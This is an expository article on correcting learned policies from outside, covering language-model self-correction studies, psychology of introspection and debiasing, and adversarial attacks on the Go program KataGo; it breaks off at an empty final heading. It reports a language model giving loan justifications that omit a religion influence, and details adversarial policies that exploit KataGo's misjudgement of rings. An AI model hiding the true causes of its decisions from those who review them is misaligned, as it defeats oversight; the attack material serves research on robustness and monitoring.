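# Correcting a learned policy's judgements from outside when it cannot monitor its own decisions

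## What it means to correct a decision-maker that cannot see its own reasons

A learned policy is any mapping from situations to decisions that comes from training or experience rather than written rules. A neural network that sorts loan applications is one, and so is a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. Such policies can decide well and still have no reliable way to identify what produced a given decision or whether it is wrong. Engineers, psychologists and public agencies have therefore looked for other ways to catch and correct errors: a second look by the same system, a reading of the network's internal states, a checking program, a backup controller, or a human with the final say.

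In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer. Two versions of one application had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other, with a written justification for each that reads sensibly on its own. The ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the approval. Religion did not appear as a factor in either justification. Across 2,500 applications, changes of this kind moved approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its written reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

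Anyone reading one of those files alone would have found little to object to. The influence shows up only when comparing files, which the researchers could do but the model could not, because it handled one application at a time. The experiment cannot show whether the model had no access to the cause or had access and left it out.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The numbers it computes between input and output are called its hidden states. Many models also write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and this can shape the answer because the model takes its own earlier text as input. But the written reasoning is also output and may leave out some of what influenced the decision, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as something to monitor, not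 as a record of the computation.

### Access, monitoring and repair

The loan case makes it easy to confuse three abilities. Access to reasons is the ability to use or report what actually caused a decision, rather than give a plausible account of it. Monitoring is the ability to judge whether a decision is likely to be wrong. Repair is the ability to replace a wrong decision with a right one. Noticing the error is not enough for repair, because something must also supply the right decision.

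A corrector often doesn't need access to a policy's reasons. If multiplying the answer to a long division by the divisor doesn't give the original number, the answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which digit is wrong. Someone can then redo the division correctly without knowing what caused the mistake. Similarly, a corrector can fix a policy's decision without knowing how the policy reached it, given a signal that the decision is wrong and a source of better ones.

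Preventing errors that have not happened yet requires knowing why a policy decides as it does. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses very accurately on a standard collection of photographs. They traced its decisions back to the pixels that contributed most and found that it relied heavily on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Checking for wrong answers on the tagged horse pictures would not have revealed this problem, because those answers were right, and predicting the failure required knowing what caused them.

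*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-monitoring in language models, distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual chance of being right. A policy that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every decision is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. A corrector needs sensitivity to choose which decisions to change. The survey cites conflicting studies on whether language models monitor themselves well.

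*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model often failed to fix the errors it noticed. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. It judged 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones. When it flagged an error, it changed the answer 97% of the time, but only about 28% to 40% of the changed answers were right. Accuracy rose to 79.2% after the second attempt, but most of the original errors remained, either because the model missed them or because it replaced one wrong answer with another.

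*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits the job more finely, into detecting, locating and correcting an error, and finds that these abilities do not vary together. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. *Position* (Chuprov, Lange and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work on classifiers with many categories, where detecting errors accurately can lower overall performance if the system has no good way to choose new labels for the items it flags.

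### The object level and the meta level

Psychologists had terms for this arrangement well before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object level, which learns, remembers or decides, and a meta level, which holds a working model of what the object level is doing. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates that model. In control, information flows from the meta level to the object level and makes it start, continue or stop an activity. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level.

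Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. A meta level that monitors but has no control is "spylike", in their word. It can observe but not intervene, like a warning light that nobody has authority to act on. A meta level that controls without monitoring issues orders but gets no information about their effects.

Nelson and Narens also sensibly accepted other psychologists' findings that people's reports about their own mental processes can be badly distorted. They argued that distorted monitoring still affects behaviour, so researchers should study it as an optics specialist studies a telescope, measuring both what it gets right and how it misleads. In one of their own experiments, they told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly on a coming test. Those people recalled 49% of the items, because they had relied on inaccurate monitoring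 to decide when to stop studying and had stopped far too early.

Outside correction moves the meta level from the policy to another program or person. Nelson and Narens, following earlier work in cybernetics, held that a controller needs a model of the process it controls. An outside corrector may barely meet this requirement. For example, a program that checks arithmetic needs only a model of correct sums to catch errors in them, and no model of the person or network that did the adding.

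### Where a corrector can act

The easiest place to correct a policy is at its output. A corrector can reject an answer, send it back for another attempt or substitute its own. Replacing the policy's decision at the moment of action is called an override. The corrector can do all this without seeing inside the policy, but the policy itself does not change, so it will make the same mistake the next time the same case comes up. In a language-model agent, the obvious place for such a check is the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools.

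A corrector with access to the network itself can also work on the hidden states, before the decision is complete. It can read them, typically with a probe (a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from them), or overwrite them. Kumaran and colleagues did both. In one test, they corrupted the information about the answer inside the model, then restored the hidden state at a single position just after the answer. This was enough to recover the model's ability to flag errors.

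Retraining changes the policy itself. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions paired with a first answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and taught them to produce the right final answer in either case. The models became better than conventionally trained ones at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Retraining is risky because it also alters decisions that nobody was considering when they chose the training examples. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, instead groups methods by when they apply (during training, during generation or after the output), which gives similar categories.

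Evaluators of a corrected policy have to decide whether to credit it with its corrector's work. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour evaluating an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. This causes little problem when judging a correction step, as long as someone has also measured the policy without correction.

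### When correction raises accuracy

Let *a* be the policy's starting accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right. Let the fix rate *f* be the share of wrong decisions that the correction step turns into right ones, and the break rate *b* the share of right decisions that it turns into wrong ones. After the step, right decisions come from two sources. Of the share *a* that was right to begin with, a fraction 1 − *b* survives. Of the share 1 − *a* that was wrong, a fraction *f* becomes right. The new accuracy is therefore

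*a*′ = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, which is positive only if

*f*/*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Yang and colleagues derive the same relation under other names. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the relation is exact accounting, not a model, provided one scores the same cases by the same rule before and after correction.

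If a policy gets 90% of 1,000 decisions right, a corrector that fixes 30% of errors will fix 30 of the 100 wrong decisions. If it also breaks 2% of the 900 right ones, that adds 18 errors, and accuracy rises to 91.2%. If it breaks 5%, that adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls to 88.5%. The corrector fixes the same number of errors in both cases, so whether it is worth using depends on the three-percentage-point difference in how often it breaks right decisions.

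The better the policy, the harsher this gets, because there are fewer errors to mend and more good decisions to spoil.

| Starting accuracy | Ratio *f*/*b* needed to break even | Break rate that cancels a 30% fix rate | Break rate that cancels a perfect fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 10% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A corrector that fixes every error made by a 99% accurate policy still does net harm if it spoils more than about 1% of the policy's good decisions.

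Yang and colleagues asked models each question in a set of school mathematics problems a second time. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The ratio of these rates was about 7.5, but with a starting accuracy of 93.6% it had to exceed 14.6 for accuracy to improve, and accuracy fell to 92.1%. Llama3-70B started at 90.7% and needed a ratio above 9.8. Its ratio was about 18, and its accuracy rose to 92.7%.

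Outside help also raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Reitich had two models re-solve 500 arithmetic problems, each after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral, reading Llama's, corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and got 10 of 173 right answers wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The result is not very surprising, since Mistral was by far the weaker solver, but it shows that a second opinion can lower accuracy.

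The two rates also tend to move together. If a corrector intervenes only on decisions it flags, its fix rate is the share of errors it flags times the share of those it then gets right. Its break rate is the share of correct decisions it flags times the share of those it then gets wrong. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Yang and colleagues saw this when they varied the instructions to a smaller Llama model. Instructions to look for mistakes raised the average fix rate from 29.3% to 48.7%, and the break rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. Instructions to be confident lowered both.

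Repeated correction cannot raise accuracy past the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the fix rate *f* and the break rate *b* stay constant from round to round, and also tests this assumption. If it holds, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*), wherever it started. With a fix rate of 30%, the limit is 93.75% for a break rate of 2% and 85.7% for a break rate of 5%. A policy already above its limit becomes less accurate when corrected, which restates the break-even condition.

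Many published results report only accuracy before and after correction, which isn't enough to work out how often correction fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich gives the example of a test in which GPT-4 rechecked its own answers and went from 191 right out of 200 to 183. It could have spoiled 8 right answers and fixed none of its errors, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9. The two rates also aren't fixed for a given model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs it had written that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When it was also given helper material from a second model, it broke 100. The formula also counts all errors equally, which is a fair simplification for trivia but a poor one for braking a car.

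### Shared errors

A shared error is a mistake that the policy and its corrector both make on the same case. If the corrector shares half of the policy's errors, the fix rate cannot exceed 50%, even if it catches all the others. In the extreme case, the corrector uses the same signal that made the decision. Kumaran and colleagues point out that if a model always gives its most probable answer and also uses probability to measure confidence, the answer it gives is by definition the one it is most confident in, so it has no grounds for concluding that it erred. A useful monitor needs evidence that is at least partly independent of what produced the decision.

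Asking the same model many times does not provide an independent check. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a language model repeats across many random samples, so that agreement among the samples looks like a sign of truth. Adding evidence from a different model's hidden states improved detection.

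## People correcting for influences they cannot feel

People who review their own judgement often lack independent evidence too, because they may not have felt what influenced it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected the best-known evidence for this, some of it from their own small experiments. In one, interviewers posing as consumer researchers set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one.

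Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. Virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, in a failed attempt to influence choices through the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first items they see.

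They explain the denials by proposing that when people are asked why they did something, they judge which of the things present would be a plausible cause, rather than remembering the process. A stocking's sheerness is a more plausible reason to like it than its place on a table. If people explain themselves this way, they should also report influences that had no effect, and in another experiment they did. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

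If people work out their reasons from shared theories, an outsider with the same theories should identify those reasons just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file. They varied five features, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and then reported how much each feature had affected their judgements. Observers who never saw the file guessed what effect each feature would have.

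| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows which features ought to count, and observers guessed those influences just as accurately. On the other three judgements, participants' reports bore little relation to what had influenced their judgements but still resembled the observers' guesses.

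### Explaining a choice one did not make

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell a genuine explanation from an invented one because nobody knows the true cause. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a way around this, called choice blindness. An experimenter shows someone photographs of two women, asks which face is more attractive, then presents the chosen picture and asks for the reasons. On some trials, the experimenter uses a card trick to present the rejected face instead.

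In the original experiment, published in 2005, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. In a follow-up, 80 people made 15 choices each, with four seconds for each pair, and the experimenters swapped three of each person's choices. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. In the other cases they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One said the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend. Another praised her big eyes and shapely mouth.

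Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations people gave after an undetected swap with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning. They found very few differences. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation. The term is more familiar from patients with brain damage, whose stories are often plainly false. Healthy people's confabulations are harder to spot because they are plausible. The similarity between the two sets of explanations does not prove that people also invent their explanations of real choices. Someone looking at the wrong photograph may describe what is attractive about it, which is easier than recalling a decision.

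### What the objections leave standing

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. The correlations in the table do not rule this out. Each is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each feature of the file, and averages cannot show whether the people a feature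 influenced most also reported the most influence.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected to the comparison with observers. A participant with real access and an observer with a good theory would both be right, so their agreement is not evidence that the participant lacks access. This objection works well against the intelligence result but less well against the other three, where participants and observers agreed on the wrong answer.

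In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to during a task, for instance by thinking aloud while solving a problem. But someone asked afterwards for a reason may have to make an inference about something they never attended to. On this view, the stocking interviews were a poor test of verbal reports in general. Nisbett and Wilson would have partly agreed, since they accepted that people know their own sensations and what they are attending to.

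*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, denies that the stocking case discredits introspection about decisions. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that they equate introspection with reasoning or looking back. A shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one, yet not know that the stockings' position had biased the comparison. This may well be a successful defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a shopper who wants to correct the choice, because the shopper still lacks access to the reasons for it.

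People can overlook a real influence on a choice when it seems an unlikely cause, and still explain the choice fluently. That finding has held up, but the broader claim that people have no direct access to their higher mental processes remains unproven.

### Four conditions for correcting a judgement

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that if people knew that order or position affected their judgements, they would correct for it and the effects would disappear. By 1994 Wilson was much less hopeful. He and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for an unwanted judgement, emotion or behaviour that results from unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. "Unwanted" means that the person would prefer not to have been influenced in that way. In *Exclusionary reasons and mental contamination*, an article on legal authority, Rocchè lists Wilson and Brekke's four conditions for avoiding it: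 noticing the influence, wanting to correct it, knowing its direction and size, and having enough mental control to adjust.

*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American attorney, Mr. Jones. She immediately finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race influenced her.

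Ms. Green can correct for an influence only if she suspects it, but she may also suspect one that isn't there. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Anyone who then raised a rating to compensate would have biased a rating that needed no correction.

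Ms. Green must also want to correct her impression, and she may not want to if she thinks it is fair. Rocchè describes an experiment by Golding and Hauselt in which people heard unflattering gossip about a teaching assistant. Some were then told that the speaker shouldn't have passed it on, and they rated the assistant about as low as people who weren't told this. Others were told that the gossip was really about someone else, and they rated the assistant higher. People apparently tried harder to discount a false story than an indiscreet one, or found it easier to do so.

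For the third condition, suppose that an influence shifts a judgement by *d* and the person, having guessed its direction correctly, estimates its size as *e*. Subtracting the estimate leaves an error of *d* − *e*. The person corrects too little if *e* is smaller than *d* and too much if it is larger, but the corrected judgement is still closer to the uninfluenced one than the original was as long as *e* is between zero and 2*d*. Correcting in the wrong direction always makes the error larger. Say that Ms. Green gave Mr. Jones 5 out of 10 but would have given him 7 if his race had not influenced her. Adding one point or three leaves the rating one point off instead of two. Adding five leaves it three points off, which is worse than not correcting it.

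Even people who know all this may be unable to adjust. In another experiment that Rocchè describes, people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes and received scores. The experimenter then revealed that all the notes were fake. Those with high scores still thought they would do well at the real task, and those with low scores thought they would do badly. One woman with a high score had explained it by deciding she was good at the task because she enjoyed the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. She kept believing this after she learned that the notes were fake.

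Experimenters who show people political misinformation usually correct it at the end of the session. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) found that these corrections also often fell short, leaving participants worse informed than if they had never seen the misinformation.

Experiments on warning people about a bias have produced mixed results. Econlib (2010), an economics website, quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary that awareness removed the bias in some experiments, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. The site adds that economists might take a mixture of overcorrection and undercorrection as a sign of rationality. Errors in both directions may cancel out across a large group, but individual judgements can still be wrong.

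### A reminder that reversed the effect

Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, tested what happens when people recall the source of a priming effect. In priming, exposure to a word or idea affects a later, unrelated judgement. The judgement usually shifts towards the idea, which psychologists call assimilation. A shift away from it is called a contrast effect.

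The 83 students who took part believed they were doing several unrelated tasks. They first heard ten tones, each preceded by a word, and for each one they classified the tone as high or low and wrote down the word. Four of the words were synonyms of "friendly" or "helpful" for half the students, and meant "dishonourable" for the rest. All the students then searched a list of numbers for multiples of seven. Next, half of each group spent 40 seconds answering questions about the tone task, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. The questions did not mention any influence.

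Finally, everyone heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend who is afraid of failing again. His behaviour is both helpful and dishonest. The students rated how likeable he was, described him in a sentence or less, and rated him on a scale from dishonest to friendly. The experimenters excluded two students who mentioned the possible influence when probed for it, which left about 20 in each group. Higher numbers are more favourable to Thomas.

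| Measure | Reminder? | After "friendly" words | After "dishonourable" words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–9) | No | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| Likeability (1–9) | Yes | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |
| Dishonest to friendly (1–9) | No | 6.15 | 4.60 | +1.55 |
| Dishonest to friendly (1–9) | Yes | 5.65 | 6.91 | −1.26 |
| Own description (1–5) | No | 2.87 | 1.85 | +1.02 |
| Own description (1–5) | Yes | 2.55 | 2.57 | −0.02 |

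Both ratings moved in the direction of the words without the reminder and in the opposite direction with it. Strack and colleagues suggest that the reminded students shifted their answers to compensate for the words and went too far. An exact correction would have brought the two reminded groups to the same average. The study had no group without priming words, so the neutral likeability rating is unknown, but at least one reminded group must have gone past it. Otherwise the neutral rating would have to be both at most 5.60 and at least 6.95.

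On likeability, the gap between the two groups moved by 2.50 points when 1.15 would have closed it. Because this was slightly more than double the change needed, the reminder reversed the gap and left the groups further apart than before. On the other scale, the gap moved by 2.81 points when 1.55 would have been enough, which is slightly less than double. The groups were too small to make much of which side of double a result falls on. These results also don't give a fix rate or a break rate, because there is no right answer to how likeable Thomas is.

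The average likeability rating rose by two points among the students who had seen the negative words and fell by half a point in the other group. Strack and colleagues suggest that the first change was larger because people expect others to be fairly nice, so they assume that a negative influence has distorted their judgement more than a positive one would and needs a larger correction.

They also distinguish between two ways of correcting. A person can set the suspect information aside and form the judgement again, which should change every later judgement of Thomas, or can simply adjust the answer, which should leave the underlying impression unchanged. The students' own descriptions fit neither account neatly. They showed neither the reversal, which should have appeared if students had formed a new impression with the same overcorrection, nor the original influence, which should have persisted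 if they had only adjusted their ratings.

The overcorrection account has a larger gap. The reminder made students think of the tone task, but nothing shows that they suspected the task of influencing them, and the analysis excluded the only two who mentioned such a suspicion. Strack and colleagues also write that they had not predicted the reversal, although they present it as part of the hypothesis in their results section.

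A contrast effect can occur without any attempt at correction. Thomas may have looked less friendly beside a fresh memory of the word "friendly", and less dishonest beside "dishonourable", much as a warm room feels cool after a sauna. Brewer and Chapman (2003) tested another explanation, taken from research on anchoring, in which a number or other starting point influences a later estimate. They also cite experiments suggesting that some judgements need more than one explanation. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) questioned the assumption that assimilation comes naturally and contrast only from correction. A setting can produce contrast to begin with, and a correction would then have to move the judgement back towards the setting.

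A mock trial that Strack and colleagues describe offers better evidence of overcorrection, because it included a comparison group that was never exposed to the influence. Jurors who saw incriminating evidence and then learned that it was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. But this may not have been overcorrection, since learning that a key piece of evidence was worthless could reasonably have made them doubt the rest of the prosecution's case.

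## Go programs that misjudge circular groups of stones

A game of Go has a clear result, so researchers can count how often a correction fails. In strong Go programs, a neural network judges the position, and a built-in search through possible continuations then corrects that judgement. Together they play better than any human. But when a group of stones closes into a large ring, the network's judgement can be badly wrong, and the search often fails to correct it.

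In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other.

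### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is the leading open-source Go program. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network takes a board position and outputs a list of plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search plays out the proposed moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and spends more computation on the moves that turn out well. Each "visit" adds roughly one position to the search tree. When the visits run out, KataGo plays the move that the search ranks highest.

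If the network proposes a move that loses a group three turns later, the search can play out those turns, find a low chance of winning, and choose another move. It works out the consequences of particular moves, which the network has to estimate. Search works very well in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that KataGo's network was about as strong as a top-100 European player without any search, and much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

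The search also helps to train the network. KataGo plays against itself, and the network learns to predict both the moves the search chose and who won. But both players have the same blind spots. If the network overrates rings, neither player tries to attack them, so the games produce little evidence of the error.

### A ring that looks safe

Wang and colleagues looked for such blind spots by training an adversary, a second program rewarded only for beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internal numbers. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

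The adversary starts a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and still predicts that it will win long after the ring is lost. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so an observer relying on it would have had almost no warning.

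People can learn to see the danger quite easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and used the same trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

A second Go program would not have been much use as a check. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it should have won practically none of these games. Wu also tried test positions by hand on several programs built by different teams and found that they misjudged rings just as KataGo did.

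### What the network may be miscounting

Wu proposed an explanation in 2023, in the comments on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, meaning that in most layers the numbers for each point on the board depend only on that point and its neighbours, so information about a large group has to travel one step at a time through many layers. Wu suggested that the network counts liberties by passing a running total along the group, with each stone adding its own liberties.

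This method works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then seem to have eight or twelve, and look safe in a race it is about to lose. A correct method would keep track of which points it had already counted, but that is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simpler method would almost always give the right answer.

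This explanation remains a hypothesis. Wu was more than 70% confident in its broad form, which combines the limits of convolutional networks with a shortage of examples. The best evidence comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away, which suggests that the closed loop, rather than the surrounded group, causes it.

In the 2026 interview, Wu gives another example of a rule that fails on rings. Players use a rough test of the corners around an eye to tell whether it is real or false, but a ring can survive with two eyes that count as false under this test. On its own, the rule would make a program underestimate a ring's chances of survival, whereas the attack depends on KataGo overestimating them. The example is therefore better evidence that ordinary rules fail on rings than that this rule causes KataGo's error.

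To look for signs of the problem inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared its hidden states on two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The hidden states were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This narrows down where the network responds to a closed ring, but it doesn't show that those channels hold a count of liberties, let alone a double count.

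### Why looking further ahead helps only partly

The original adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network playing without search. The share of games it failed to win when KataGo did search is therefore a rough estimate of how often search corrects the network's mistakes, counted per game rather than per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Share of losses averted by search |
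|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | – |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 28% |

The last two figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helped. However, ten million visits took over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

The search does so little because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It rates a move at roughly the average of the network's estimates for the positions that follow. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in positions where the ring is already lost, averaging a thousand more of these estimates still gives about 99%. The rating falls only when the search reaches positions so close to the capture that the network evaluates them as lost.

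Searching that far ahead takes a great many visits. If the search considered just three moves at every turn, it could cover every line of play seven moves deep with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, it could cover every line fourteen moves deep. The real search is selective and follows some lines much further, but it uses the network's proposals and estimates to choose those lines, and the same network to predict the opponent's replies. If the network rates attacks on the ring poorly, the search will spend few visits on the attack that is about to succeed.

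### Repairs that worked until the next adversary

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with rings already on the board, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, a network trained this way won all 50 of its games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against such networks, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

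In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

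The table gives adversaries' win rates against each repaired network, including one figure from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the 27% for December 2023.

| Repaired network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
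| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Final adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

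These rates show that KataGo remained beatable at search budgets far above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues say it needs to outplay humans. They don't show that the May 2024 network was worse than its predecessor, because they depend on how long each adversary trained as well as on how weak the network was.

The nine-round defender beat each adversary from the first eight rounds, usually more than 95% of the time with enough search. But the new attack won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, even though the attack had never played any of the earlier defenders and its training used less than 5% of the computing power that the defender's did. The attack's win rate fell to 4% at eight times as many visits, so search was a far better defence against this attack than it had been in the original KataGo. The final adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

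All the attacks in the table captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues judged that these differences were subtle to humans and barely changed how hard the attacks were to defend against. The differences affected the network a great deal, so the researchers concluded that what it had learned did not carry over smoothly from one variation to another.

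Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, suggest that the network may be missing more than one simple concept. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. It may be in a capturing race with a group inside it, a group outside it or both, and it may contain another ring. Even professionals who have studied capturing races all their lives find some of them difficult. But the network also fails on rings that people find simple, and practice on ordinary races does not seem to help it enough with these.

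Tseng and colleagues tested the convolutional half of Wu's explanation by training a vision transformer from scratch on its own games. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. With twice that many visits, it still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. These results rule out convolution as the sole cause. The shortage of examples could still be to blame, since a transformer can learn a shortcut too.

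The researchers also found a "gift" attack that does not involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones in order to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. Wu explained that the mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so search can correct it more easily than a mistake about a ring.

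### Where the weakness stands now

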